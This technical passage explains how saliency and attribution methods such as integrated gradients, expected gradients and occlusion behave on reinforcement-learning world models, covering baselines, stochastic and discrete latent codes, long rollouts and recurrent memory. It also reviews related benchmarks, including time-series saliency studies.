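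Expected gradients avoids having to choose a single baseline image by drawing many baselines from the training data and averaging the attributions over them. The averaged attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If a Breakout model predicts a reward of 1 for a clip and 0.05 on average, the attributions add up to 0.95. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the sum takes more samples to converge. For a world model, it makes sense to draw whole clips, since frames drawn one by one would show a ball that jumps around. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) discusses the need to align a baseline heartbeat with the input, and a baseline clip in which the ball bounces a few frames earlier would be misaligned in the same way.

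Actions need a baseline as well. A discrete action can't be half "left", so the simplest choice is to keep the recorded actions fixed along the whole path. The baseline then combines these actions with frames that they didn't produce, and this combination may be unlike anything in training.

A common rule is to choose a baseline with a prediction near zero, so that the attributions explain the whole prediction. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) applies this rule to models used for robot planning. The rule alone isn't enough to choose a baseline. In Breakout, almost every frame without an imminent hit has a predicted reward near zero, so thousands of frames qualify. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that a tiny, carefully designed change to an image can bring its score to zero. If the altered image were the baseline, the map would show traces of that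 change.

Experiments have not settled which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measured how quickly an image classifier's score for the correct class fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. When the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, the blurred baseline did equally well, which suggests that such tests favour baselines that resemble whatever replaces the removed pixels.

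A baseline chosen for the specific question is usually better than any of these. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends this for medical data, where the ideal baseline is the same patient's data without the disease. It proves that integrated gradients would then give credit only to the diseased parts, and that the bound on the error shrinks as the baseline gets closer to this ideal. In Breakout, the equivalent is the same clip with the ball painted black in every frame. The attributions then sum to the effect of removing the ball from the whole clip, and show how that effect divides among the frames. Occluding the ball in one frame at a time can miss this effect when the frames are redundant.

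### Half-faded frames and other paths

The path from a black baseline to a real clip passes through frames in which the wall, the digits and the ball are all dim. Breakout never produces such frames, so training does little to control the gradients there. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted a classifier's output along the path, it rose quickly at small values of $\alpha$ and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from the faintest images. Plotting the target against $\alpha$ is a quick way to check for this. If the predicted reward climbs to 3 halfway along and returns to 1, much of the map describes how the model reacts to dim frames.

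Choosing a baseline closer to the input helps keep the path within the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* contrasts a path from a zero baseline, which begins outside the training data, with one from a blurred baseline, which can stay inside it. When only the ball fades along the path, the rest of the screen looks normal throughout. However, the midpoint between two normal frames can still be abnormal. If the ball is on the left in one frame and on the right in the other, the midpoint shows two dim balls.

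A zero baseline causes a further problem for sequences. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out that it makes all time steps fade in together, so the relations between them never break. For example, the path from black to a Breakout clip never includes an input where the ball is visible in frame 3 but missing in frame 4. Their method keeps random segments of the sequence at their real values while the rest fades in, and averages over many choices of segments.

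In the two-frame example, suppose frame 1, frame 2 or both fade, with equal probability. Frame 1 scores 0 when it fades alone and 1/3 when both fade, an average of 0.17. Frame 2 scores 0.5 when it fades alone and 2/3 when both fade, an average of 0.58. The total is 0.75 instead of 1, which shows that the method gives up completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested it mainly on classifiers with a gated recurrent unit, the type of recurrent network that DreamerV3 also uses. For their measure, they removed the highest-scoring points one after another and added up the changes in the prediction. On hospital records, this sum rose only from 0.342 to 0.366, with a standard error of 0.021 for each figure. On boiler data, it more than doubled, from 0.75 to 1.58.

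Other researchers have changed the path. Kapishnikov (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, brought in the least important pixels first, which reduced noise outside the object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several more variants, including paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image and paths that a generative model keeps close to realistic images.

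A different path with the same endpoints can't change the total, but it can change how the total is divided:

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 fades in first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both fade in together | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Frame 2 fades in first | 0 | 1 |

The path in the first row adds frames in the order they arrived, so each frame gets credit for what it adds to the earlier ones. This is a reasonable alternative to the straight-line path for a world model, but when frames contain redundant information, it gives more credit to the older ones.

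Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested whether realistic paths improve attribution maps. Methods that build a path with a generative model usually also change the baseline from black to a noise image, so it was unclear which change improved the maps. They separated the two effects using three image datasets, two classifiers and nine quality measures. With a diffusion model, replacing the curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. With a second generative model, the straight line was better in 10 comparisons, worse in 13 and not detectably different in 25. They also proved that the ideal path is a straight line for one family of these methods, based on optimal transport.

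Averaging straight paths from 16 random noise images, with no generative model, ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. In the test that deletes high-scoring pixels, where lower is better, it scored 0.09, against 0.26 for a black baseline. This is good evidence that, for image classifiers, the baseline matters more than the shape of the path. The advantage over black may be partly due to the tests, which replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, close to the centre of the noise. Noise is also a strange baseline for Breakout, because most of the screen is black and a noise image is unlike any frame in the game.

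### A case study on I-JEPA

Challagundla and colleagues used integrated gradients to test whether attention weights show what a joint-embedding model depends on. They attributed I-JEPA's error in predicting a hidden part of an image to the visible patches. The baseline replaced the embedding (internal description) of each visible patch with the mean embedding, and the path from the baseline to the real embeddings had 50 steps. For each of the predictor's four layers, they compared the patches' attributions with the attention weights from the hidden part to those patches.

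The rank correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero in three of the four layers and modestly positive in the fourth. Challagundla and colleagues conclude that the patches with the most attention are often not the ones that matter most causally.

The conclusion is plausible and agrees with Bastings and Filippova's argument that attention describes only one point in the computation. But the experiment uses integrated gradients as the ground truth without testing their accuracy. A low correlation shows that the two rankings differ, and either could be wrong. Both could even be right, since each layer's attention describes one step, whereas the attributions cover the whole predictor.

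Integrated gradients may be unreliable here for several reasons. All the embeddings move from the mean to their real values together, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) explains that such a joint path does not measure the effect of changing one part alone. That paper studies attention heads in language models, where a separate path for each head gives its exact effect but takes 10,240 backward passes for 1,024 heads at ten steps each. *FlyHack* compared integrated gradients with the measured effects of replacing single connections and found rank correlations of only 0.57 and 0.39 for the two behaviours it tested, even with a matching baseline. Attributions, unlike attention, can also be negative. A patch that reduces the error has a negative attribution, so ranking by signed scores could put the most helpful patches last.

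The case study also provides little evidence about predictions over time, since I-JEPA only fills in parts of still images. The attributions stop at the embeddings, where the encoder has already mixed information from different patches, so a high score for a patch does not mean that the pixels in that patch mattered.

A direct test would replace each method's highest-ranked patches with the mean embedding and compare how much the prediction error rises. Challagundla and colleagues' software includes a measure of this kind, but they do not report it for I-JEPA.

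## Sampled and discrete latent states

Gradient saliency and integrated gradients both need a prediction that changes smoothly as a pixel changes. Many world models interrupt this smooth change between the encoder and the reward head, where they draw the latent code at random or pick it from a fixed list. Occlusion needs no derivative, but random draws still add noise to its scores.

How serious the problem is depends on the model:

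| Model | Step between the pixels and the prediction | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet, first Dreamer | Random draw from a Gaussian distribution | True, for a given draw |
| DreamerV2, DreamerV3 | Random draw of categories | Substitute |
| IRIS | Choice of the nearest entry in a vocabulary | None from the reward to the pixels |
| DIAMOND (generated frames) | Random starting noise, three denoising passes, rounding | True, apart from the rounding |

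### Gaussian codes

PlaNet draws its latent code from a Gaussian distribution. Hafner and colleagues train it with reparameterised samples. The model first draws standard noise $\varepsilon$, which doesn't depend on the frame, and then scales and shifts it:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = \mu'(x) + \sigma'(x)\,\varepsilon$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the code is a smooth function of the pixels, so a true gradient exists, but it depends on the draw. Suppose brightening a ball pixel raises the mean $\mu$ at a rate of 1 and, by making the ball easier to see, lowers the spread $\sigma$ at a rate of 2. If the predicted reward is $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, the gradient is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Draws of −1, 0.5 and 1 give gradients of 3, 0 and −1, so brightening the same pixel in the same frame can seem to raise the predicted reward, leave it unchanged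 or lower it.

The average over many draws is 1, which is the gradient of the average predicted reward. With 100 draws, the standard error is still 0.2.

Integrated gradients also works if $\varepsilon$ stays the same along the whole path, including at the baseline. The attributions then sum to the change in the prediction for that draw. With fresh noise at every step, the sum is only a noisy estimate of the average change, and a failed completeness check could be due to this noise or to using too few steps.

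### Categorical codes

DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian code with a set of categorical variables, each taking one of a fixed number of values. The model represents each value as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1. A small change to a pixel changes the probability of each value, but the sampled vector either stays the same or switches to a different one-hot vector.

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, train through this jump with a straight-through gradient, which takes one line of code:

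$$z = s + p - \mathrm{sg}(p)$$

Here $s$ is the sampled one-hot vector, $p$ holds the class probabilities, and $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the software treat its argument as a constant. In the forward pass the last two terms cancel, so the reward head receives the ordinary sample. In the backward pass only the middle term has a derivative, so the software uses the gradient of the probabilities in place of the sample's gradient. DreamerV3 uses the same technique.

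Hafner and colleagues describe the resulting gradient as biased but low in variance. Averaging over draws doesn't remove the bias. For example, if a code $z$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the head computes $z^2$, the average reward is $p$, because $z^2 = z$ for both values. Its gradient with respect to the pixel is $p'$. The straight-through gradient is $2z\,p'$, which averages $2p\,p'$. This is 1.8 times the correct value at $p = 0.9$ and 0.2 times the correct value at $p = 0.1$. The average would be exact if the head were linear in the code, but DreamerV3's reward head is a multilayer network.

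DreamerV3's predictions also always depend on the draw. To keep training stable, Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable, so none can become fully certain. The code in the version that Yao and colleagues studied had 32 variables with 16 values each. Even if the network were certain about all 32, at least one would take a value other than its most likely one in about 26% of draws. Two runs on the same untouched frame can therefore differ even when the network is certain about what the frame shows.

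### A threshold example

A one-pixel example shows how a substitute gradient affects attributions. Suppose the code $z$ is 1 if the pixel's value $x$ exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The pixel's actual value is 0.8 and its baseline is 0. One head computes the reward as $r = z$ and another as $r = z^2$. The two heads give the same reward for every code, so both predictions change from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value.

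The true gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. An identity straight-through gradient ignores the threshold and sets $\partial z/\partial x = 1$:

| Method | Head computes $z$ | Head computes $z^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, true gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient saliency, straight-through | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, true gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, straight-through | 0.8 | 0.6 |
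| Occlusion, fill value 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.8 is the change in the pixel's value multiplied by a gradient of 1. For the second head, the gradient is $2z$, which is 0 until the pixel passes 0.5 and then 2 for the remaining 37.5% of the path, so the attribution is $0.8 \times 0.375 \times 2 = 0.6$.

Completeness fails because neither 0.8 nor 0.6 equals the change of 1. Adding steps doesn't close the gap, because the sums converge to the wrong totals. A gap that persists as steps are added is therefore a useful sign of a discrete choice somewhere on the path. True gradients give an attribution of zero, which also violates the sensitivity axiom.

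Implementation invariance fails too, because two models that agree on every input get different scores. This could easily happen in practice, because training fits the reward head only at one-hot codes, and the reward loss doesn't constrain how steeply the head's output rises between them. Two training runs could therefore end with the same predictions and different saliency maps.

A straight-through gradient can also produce a nonzero attribution for a pixel that did not change the prediction. If the pixel's real value were 0.4, it would stay below the threshold and the prediction would stay at 0, but integrated gradients would still assign the pixel 0.4 under the first head.

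The straight-through gradient can also have the wrong sign. *AAC* (2026), a paper on landmark-based search in graphs, gives an example with two options, where the first has a value of 2 and the second has a value of 1. A smooth version of the objective puts a weight $p$ on the first option and equals $|3p - 1|$. At $p = 0.4$ its slope is 3, but the straight-through gradient is −3. The straight-through gradient integrates to 0 from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$, although the value rises by 1. In a saliency map, the same error would mark a pixel as lowering a reward that it raises.

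These results depend on both the model and the substitute. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) explains that a programmer can choose among many smooth functions for the backward pass without changing the forward pass. In the threshold example, a sigmoid with a steepness of 10 would give attributions of 0.95 and 0.91 instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Existing tools already use different substitutes. The software of Challagundla and colleagues samples categorical codes with a Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces the hard choice with a smooth one whose sharpness depends on a temperature. Anyone reporting a map made this way should include the temperature.

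Substitute gradients can still carry useful information. Hutson and colleagues derived pixel weights from gradients that passed through DreamerV3's sampled code, and these weights helped the agent in the distracting environment. Yao and colleagues trained edits to world models' internal activations by passing gradients through four future steps. Compared with training on the current step alone, this improved the later predictions in five of nine combinations of model and task. For DIAMOND, the average gain over eight steps rose from 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points on one task and fell from 0.4 to −1.2 on another. Both studies used the gradient to improve something, which requires it to point roughly the right way on average, whereas an attribution for one pixel in one frame requires it to be accurate for that pixel and frame.

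### Tokens in IRIS

IRIS encodes each frame deterministically. Its encoder produces 16 vectors, and the autoencoder replaces each with the nearest vector in its vocabulary. Micheli and colleagues train the autoencoder with a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the chosen vector to the encoder's output, as in the identity version of the threshold example.

That copied gradient helps the encoder learn to reconstruct images, but it has no connection to the predicted reward. The transformer receives only the index of each chosen entry and looks it up in its own embedding table. The vectors in that table have 256 numbers, while the autoencoder's have 512, so the software couldn't simply copy a gradient from one to the other. A backward pass from the reward stops at the transformer's table, and the pixels receive no gradient. A blank map from IRIS therefore doesn't show whether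 the pixels matter.

In *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), a successor to IRIS, the transformer receives continuous image embeddings alongside discrete tokens. This partly restores the gradient path, because gradients can pass through the embeddings, but the resulting saliency map would leave out whatever the model learns from the tokens.

Pixel occlusion works on IRIS without such changes, though its scores change in jumps. If hiding a patch doesn't change any of the 16 tokens, the attribution is exactly zero. That zero can be correct even when the patch contains something important in the game, because the encoder may have discarded it. Micheli and colleagues found that in the Atari game Alien, 16 tokens per frame were often too few to preserve the player's character in the reconstructed image.

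### Diffusion models

DIAMOND's reward network takes frames directly, so a reward predicted from real frames has an ordinary gradient. Generated frames are harder to handle because Alonso and colleagues run the denoising network three times per frame, and the past frames enter each pass. The gradient for a past frame therefore combines its effects on all three passes. Their sampling method draws random noise only at the start, so fixing that noise makes the whole computation deterministic.

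According to Yao and colleagues, the generated frames go through one discrete step, in which DIAMOND's sampler quantises its output by rounding pixel values to fixed levels. They passed gradients straight through this step. This substitute does little harm here because rounding to 256 levels moves a pixel by at most 0.2% of its range, whereas the threshold in the earlier example moves 0.51 to 1.

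The more serious problem is that the gradient can miss a change in how likely each outcome is. In the game Boxing, the opponent's movements are unpredictable. Alonso and colleagues show that a single denoising pass blends the possible positions into a blur, while several passes settle on one position, determined by the starting noise. If a pixel makes a move to the left more likely, the gradient for most noise samples shows only a slight shift in the chosen position. The change in likelihood appears as a very large gradient for the few samples near the boundary between outcomes, and a small set of samples may include none of them.

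An analyst could avoid this problem by explaining the average of all possible next frames instead of a sampled frame. The best possible single-pass prediction is that average, and its gradient includes changes in the frames' probabilities. This approach follows from the mathematics, but it would explain a blurrier prediction than the one the agent uses. In Breakout the difference should be small, because Alonso and colleagues found that one pass predicted the game accurately.

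Dreamer 4's representations are continuous, so they have a true gradient with respect to the pixels. But Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the past representations when generating frames, so an analyst has to fix both this noise and the noise from which each new frame starts.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence from world models |
|---|---|---|
| Explain class probabilities | Leaves out the reward head or changes its input | None; follows from the mathematics |
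| Start from token embeddings | 16 scores per frame in IRIS instead of 4,096 | Tested on I-JEPA's continuous patches, not on discrete tokens |
| Average over draws with shared noise | Many runs per map | Shared noise tested for internal edits, not for saliency maps |
| Use occlusion | At least one run per patch | Tested on IRIS by replacing tokens |

The encoder's class probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so integrated gradients satisfies completeness when the target is one of these probabilities. *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (2019) similarly computed gradients for concepts in the latent space of image autoencoders. A map for a class probability shows why the model produced a code, but not how the code affects the reward. Feeding the probabilities into the reward head instead of a sample would restore the link to the reward, but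 the head would receive blends of codes that it was not trained on.

For a reward predicted at the current step, the analyst can estimate the gradient of the average reward more exactly. The analyst draws one code, tries all 16 values of each variable in turn while holding the other 31 variables fixed, and records the rewards. Multiplying each reward by the gradient of that value's probability and summing the products gives an unbiased estimate. This takes 512 runs of the small reward head and one backward pass through the encoder, whereas trying every combination of values would take $16^{32}$ runs, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The estimate relies on the model drawing the 32 variables independently, and it still needs averaging over several draws.

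*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) offers another mathematical remedy. It splits a function into a continuous part and a part made of jumps, and assigns credit for each separately. In the threshold example, the pixel would receive the full 1. The method assumes that each jump occurs when a single input crosses a threshold, as in a decision tree, but a world model's code usually changes because of many pixels together.

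Starting from token embeddings avoids the discrete choice, because the reward is a smooth function of the vectors that enter the transformer. In IRIS, each of the 16 scores would cover about 16 × 16 pixels. Micheli and colleagues also trained versions with 64 tokens per frame, which would reduce this to about 8 × 8. Integrated gradients would still evaluate the transformer at vectors between a baseline and a real token, which it never receives in normal use. Challagundla and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on I-JEPA, whose patches are continuous, and were still working on full-scale Dreamer studies.

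Averaging over draws gives correct gradients for Gaussian codes and reduces the noise in occlusion for every sampled model. Occlusion needs far fewer runs if the runs with and without the patch hidden share the same noise. Suppose a code is 1 with probability 0.90 on the untouched frame and 0.88 with a patch hidden, and the reward equals the code, so the patch's attribution is 0.02. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 7,800 pairs of runs with separate draws, but only about 780 with shared draws. A patch that has no effect gets exactly zero with shared draws, while with separate draws the two codes would differ in 18% of pairs.

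Repeating the draw takes relatively little computation for a reward at the current step, because the encoder's output doesn't depend on the draw. The analyst runs the encoder once for each hidden patch and repeats only the draw and the reward head. For later rewards, the dynamics have to run again for every draw. Yao and colleagues used three noise seeds per comparison and averaged over many episodes. Three draws are enough for an average over a dataset but too few for a map of a single frame.

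Occlusion is the safest choice for the discrete models because it measures the actual change in the output, but on IRIS, Zhang tested it only on tokens, not on pixels or the predicted reward. Discrete codes also make occlusion more sensitive to the fill value. In the threshold example, a fill of 0.6 leaves the pixel above the threshold and gives an attribution of 0, while a fill of 0.4 gives 1. Trying several fill values and recording whether the code changed can distinguish a zero caused by an unchanged code from one where the code changed but the predicted reward did not.

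## Memory and long rollouts

A ball that appeared ten frames ago can still affect the reward a world model predicts now, because the latent state carries information forward. For the gradient, the number of steps in between matters as much as the codes sampled along the way. By the chain rule, the derivative of a target $y_T$ at step $T$ with respect to the observation $x_t$ is a product with one factor for each step:

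$$\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y_T}{\partial h_T}\left(\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

In this formula, $h_i$ stands for everything the model passes on from step $i$, including the latent code. If each factor in the brackets were a single number, ten factors of 0.5 would multiply to about 0.001, and ten factors of 1.2 to about 6.2. With 0.5, the pixels of an old frame are a thousand times fainter than the same pixels ten frames later, so a map with one colour scale shows only the last few frames. With 1.2, the oldest frames look the most important. Scaling each frame separately hides both patterns, so it helps to report each frame's total saliency next to its map.

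In a real model each factor is a matrix, which can shrink changes in some directions and stretch them in others. Yao and colleagues show that if every matrix shrinks all changes by at least a fixed proportion, the influence of a small change decays geometrically. If the matrices stretch or rotate some changes, the influence can persist, grow or change sign. The matrices also depend on the actions and the random draws, so a saliency map made for one action sequence may not hold for another.

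Both growth and decay occur in practice. Yao and colleagues replaced an internal activation with the one the model would have computed from the real frame, then measured how much the later predictions improved. In DIAMOND, the improvement on the survival game Crafter was 12.8 percentage points one step later and averaged 10.8 over eight steps. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, it was 6.0 points one step later and averaged 9.0 over eight steps.

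### Memory that works like a switch

A gradient that fades for earlier frames can be correct. If the memory in the two-frame example ran for longer, with $m_T = 0.5\,m_{T-1} + x_T$, a frame from ten steps back would contribute only about a thousandth of its brightness, so its map should be faint.

It would be wrong for a memory that works like a switch. Suppose the first frame sets $h_0$ to 0.96 if the ball is heading left and to −0.96 if it is heading right, and each later step computes $h_i = \tanh(2h_{i-1})$. This function leaves both values almost exactly where they are, so the model keeps the ball's direction indefinitely. But its slope at those values is only 0.17, which leaves almost no gradient after ten steps. If the target is $h_{10}$ and the ball is heading left, the first frame gets these scores:

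| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.00000002 |
| Integrated gradients from 0, 50 steps | under 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients from 0, 1,000 steps | 0.95 |
| Occlusion, fill value 0 | 0.96 |

Integrated gradients needs many steps because the output rises from 0 to nearly 0.96 within the first 1% of the path, and a longer memory makes this rise even steeper. The completeness check shows that 50 steps are too few.

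Occlusion works here only with the right fill value. A fill of 0.01 would drift back up to 0.96 within the ten steps and make the first frame look irrelevant. Replacing that frame with one in which the ball moves the other way is safer, and changes the output by 1.92.

### Chaotic dynamics

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average until they are as large as the system allows. A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and folds anything above 1 back down:

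$$h_i = \begin{cases} 2h_{i-1} & \text{if } h_{i-1} < 0.5 \\ 2 - 2h_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The slope at each step is always 2 or −2, so the gradient after ten steps is 1,024 or −1,024. If the input is a pixel in an ordinary image, the smallest possible change is one grey level, or about 0.004. Multiplying this change by the gradient gives a predicted change of about 4 in the output, although the output always stays between 0 and 1. The gradient also changes sign about every 0.001, so it doesn't even give the direction of the effect.

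Averaging signed gradients over noisy inputs cancels most of them and leaves a nearly blank map. This is reasonable, because a pixel whose gradients cancel has no predictable effect on average. Occlusion scores stay bounded, but they also become uninformative. Once small differences have had time to grow, hiding almost any patch that affects the state leads to an unrelated future, so all such patches look about equally important.

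Over shorter horizons, gradients through a rollout can be useful. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) used them to choose actions with PlaNet's world model. The planner started from random action sequences, predicted the reward for each, and adjusted the actions along the gradient. After 100,000 training steps it scored 663 on a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, against 82 for PlaNet's original planner, which uses no gradients. On Cartpole it did worse than the original planner, scoring 470 against 563. The main weakness reported in the paper is local optima, where every small change to the actions lowers the predicted reward although a large change would raise it. A saliency map made from the same gradients would also miss the effects of large changes. The paper also took gradients with respect to actions, not pixels in earlier frames.

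### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues showed in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) that the fading can hide information a network demonstrably uses. They studied the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what enters its memory, what stays and what affects the output. Its designers added the gates to help information survive over many steps.

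According to their derivation, most terms in the step-by-step derivative vanish over time. The remaining terms depend on the forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much memory each step keeps. Over 70 steps, a gate of 0.9 gives a factor of about 0.0006, while a gate of 0.99 gives about 0.5. Their formula also multiplies in the output gate at every step, which probably overstates the decay, because an LSTM's memory cell passes directly from one step to the next without going through that gate. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the formula.

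The synthetic sequences were random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. In each sequence, a block of features and time steps was raised by 1 for one class and lowered by 1 for the other, so only the block distinguished the classes. With the block in the middle of the sequence, from step 30 to step 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, but the overlap between its gradient map and the input was 0.000. With the block at the end, accuracy was 100% and the overlap was 0.019. The measure counts the noise as part of the input, so even a perfect map would score well below 1.

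The result for a block at the start is less useful because accuracy was 53.4%, close to chance. The overlap was again 0.000, but the network may never have learned to use the block, in which case a blank map may be correct.

To remedy this, the researchers modified the LSTM to receive a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at each step, which gives the gradient a short path back to early inputs. This network reached 100% accuracy and an overlap of 0.124 with the block in the middle.

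They also tested networks that used brain scans to identify which task a person was performing. Each recording contained a period of activity followed by rest. A network trained only on the rest periods did no better than chance, so the useful information had to come from the activity. Yet over 70% of the points in the top tenth of the ordinary LSTM's map came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the points that the modified network had ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The ordinary LSTM evidently depended on earlier points that its own gradient map had missed.

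A later remedy changes the network's training instead of its design. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, repeatedly hide the inputs with the smallest gradients during training and penalise the network if its prediction changes. They report that this reduces vanishing saliency in recurrent networks. In one image experiment, the method made each pass through the data about three times slower. The resulting map also explains the retrained network rather than the original.

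These studies concern classifiers, whereas DreamerV3 uses a different recurrent unit and predicts something at every step. A reward at step 14 may depend mostly on recent frames anyway. Fading is more likely to mislead when the model has to remember something that has left the screen.

### The time-series benchmark

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether other saliency methods or networks avoid these failures. They built 70 synthetic datasets by combining different arrangements of informative points with seven kinds of background signal. Each sequence had 50 features and 50 time steps. They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, their modified LSTM, a convolutional network for sequences and a transformer. They applied ten saliency methods to each, including gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated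 gradients and occlusion, with random scores as a control.

They replaced the highest-scoring points with values from the background signal, so the altered sequences still resembled the training data. They then measured how far accuracy fell and how many of the high-scoring points were truly informative. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%, which rules out the problem with the early block in the 2019 study.

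Most combinations of network and method failed to find the informative features over time. For the LSTM, no method was clearly better than random scores. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every feature within them.

The equivalent failure in a world model would be a map that picks out the right frame but highlights the whole screen. More encouragingly, the maps in the same benchmark did separate informative from uninformative points when the researchers treated a whole sequence as an image and gave it to an ordinary convolutional network. A world model usually processes each frame with a convolutional encoder and the sequence with something else, so it is unclear which result applies. Ismail and colleagues could not explain mathematically why combining time and features causes the failure.

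Their proposed solution, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and features separately:

1. Make a saliency map $R(X)$ for the original sequence $X$.
2. Hide everything at time step $t$, make a new map, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total, $\Delta_t^{\text{time}}$, is the relevance of that step.
3. For each step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, hide one feature at a time and add up the changes in the same way. This gives $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$.
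4. Multiply the two numbers to get the final score:

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t} = \Delta_t^{\text{time}} \times \Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$$

The method measures changes in the saliency map rather than in the prediction, so it can reveal inputs that a saturated gradient misses. In the two-frame example, both gradients are zero, but hiding frame 2 lowers $m$ to 0.5, where the gradients are 0.5 and 1. The map changes by 1.5, so frame 2 gets a high relevance score.

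With the convolutional sequence network, rescaling raised the gradient's combined precision and recall score from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when its position varied. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, possibly because the noise SmoothGrad adds changes the map.

Rescaling takes a lot of computation on images. Hiding each pixel position separately in five 64 × 64 frames could require 20,480 extra saliency maps. Hiding 8 × 8 patches instead requires at most 320, plus five for hiding whole frames.

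### What later work confirmed or revised

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the benchmark's warning. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), a study of lung scans, still describes dependence between time steps as a source of misleading scores and presents temporal saliency rescaling as a way to adapt integrated gradients.

The benchmark's finding that important time steps are the easier part to identify may not extend to forecasting, which is closer to a world model's task than classifying a planted block. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) compared forecasting networks and found it difficult to identify the importance of each time step exactly, even with a network designed to do so.

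One reason is that the evidence is often spread over several time steps. In Breakout, for example, no single frame contains the ball's speed. *TimeSliver* (2026) notes that many time steps can each hold part of the information, so it tests its scores by keeping the highest-ranked steps and hiding the rest, instead of removing a few top steps and expecting the prediction to collapse.

Newer methods account for time directly, and *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) treats them as a separate family. FIT measures how far hiding a feature shifts the predicted distribution. Dynamask learns a mask that keeps or hides each point. WinIT removes features over sliding windows to capture delayed effects, and TimeSHAP calculates Shapley values for events and features. WinIT suits a world model best, because a ball seen in frame 10 may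 matter only for the reward at step 14.

In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) question whether single time points are the right unit for saliency. A heart rate, for example, is a frequency, so it can't be found at any single moment of the signal. They extend integrated gradients to any description of the signal that can be computed smoothly from the original and converted back, such as its frequencies or its trend and seasonal parts. In a game, the equivalent might be the rhythm at which an enemy appears, which a frame-by-frame map would spread over many pixels.

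### Maps that move

A map may highlight the right time step but the wrong location. Essafouri and colleagues measured this with the network that forecasts rain around Paris from high-altitude wind. For 100 heavy-rain events over Paris in 2023, they added random noise to the wind and recomputed the gradient map. They tracked the map's centre of mass and its peak, the point with the largest gradient.

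In a one-hour forecast, noise that raised the forecast error by less than 1% moved the centre by an average of 10 to 15 km (four to six grid points) and the peak by up to about 32 km. In a five-hour forecast, where the network ran five times on its own output, the noise moved the peak by about 115 km but changed the forecast error by less than 1.5%. That distance is about 8% of the height of the forecast area. On a 64-pixel Breakout frame, 8% would be five pixels, enough to move a highlight off the ball.

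Essafouri and colleagues give several reasons why noise could move a gradient instead of just making it stronger or weaker:

- Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window and sends the whole gradient back to it. If noise makes a neighbouring value the largest, the gradient moves there.
- Noise can switch on rectifiers that were off, which opens new routes for the gradient.
- In an attention layer, the weights that route information forward also route the gradient back. Noise can change which places attend to which.

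In a rollout, each step can add its own displacement. The researchers describe this analysis as diagnostic, not formal. They report that their forecasting network's encoder shrinks its input with strided convolutions, not max pooling, so the first reason probably doesn't explain the movement they measured.

It is also unclear whether the maps that changed under noise are wrong. A gradient at a noisy input may correctly describe the network's sensitivity at that input, and nobody knows the true map for this network. Forecast error rose by less than 1% even with strong noise, up to 40% of the wind's full range. Either the network averages out the noise, or its rain forecast hardly depends on that wind channel. In the second case, the gradient map would describe a weak effect, and its instability would be less surprising.

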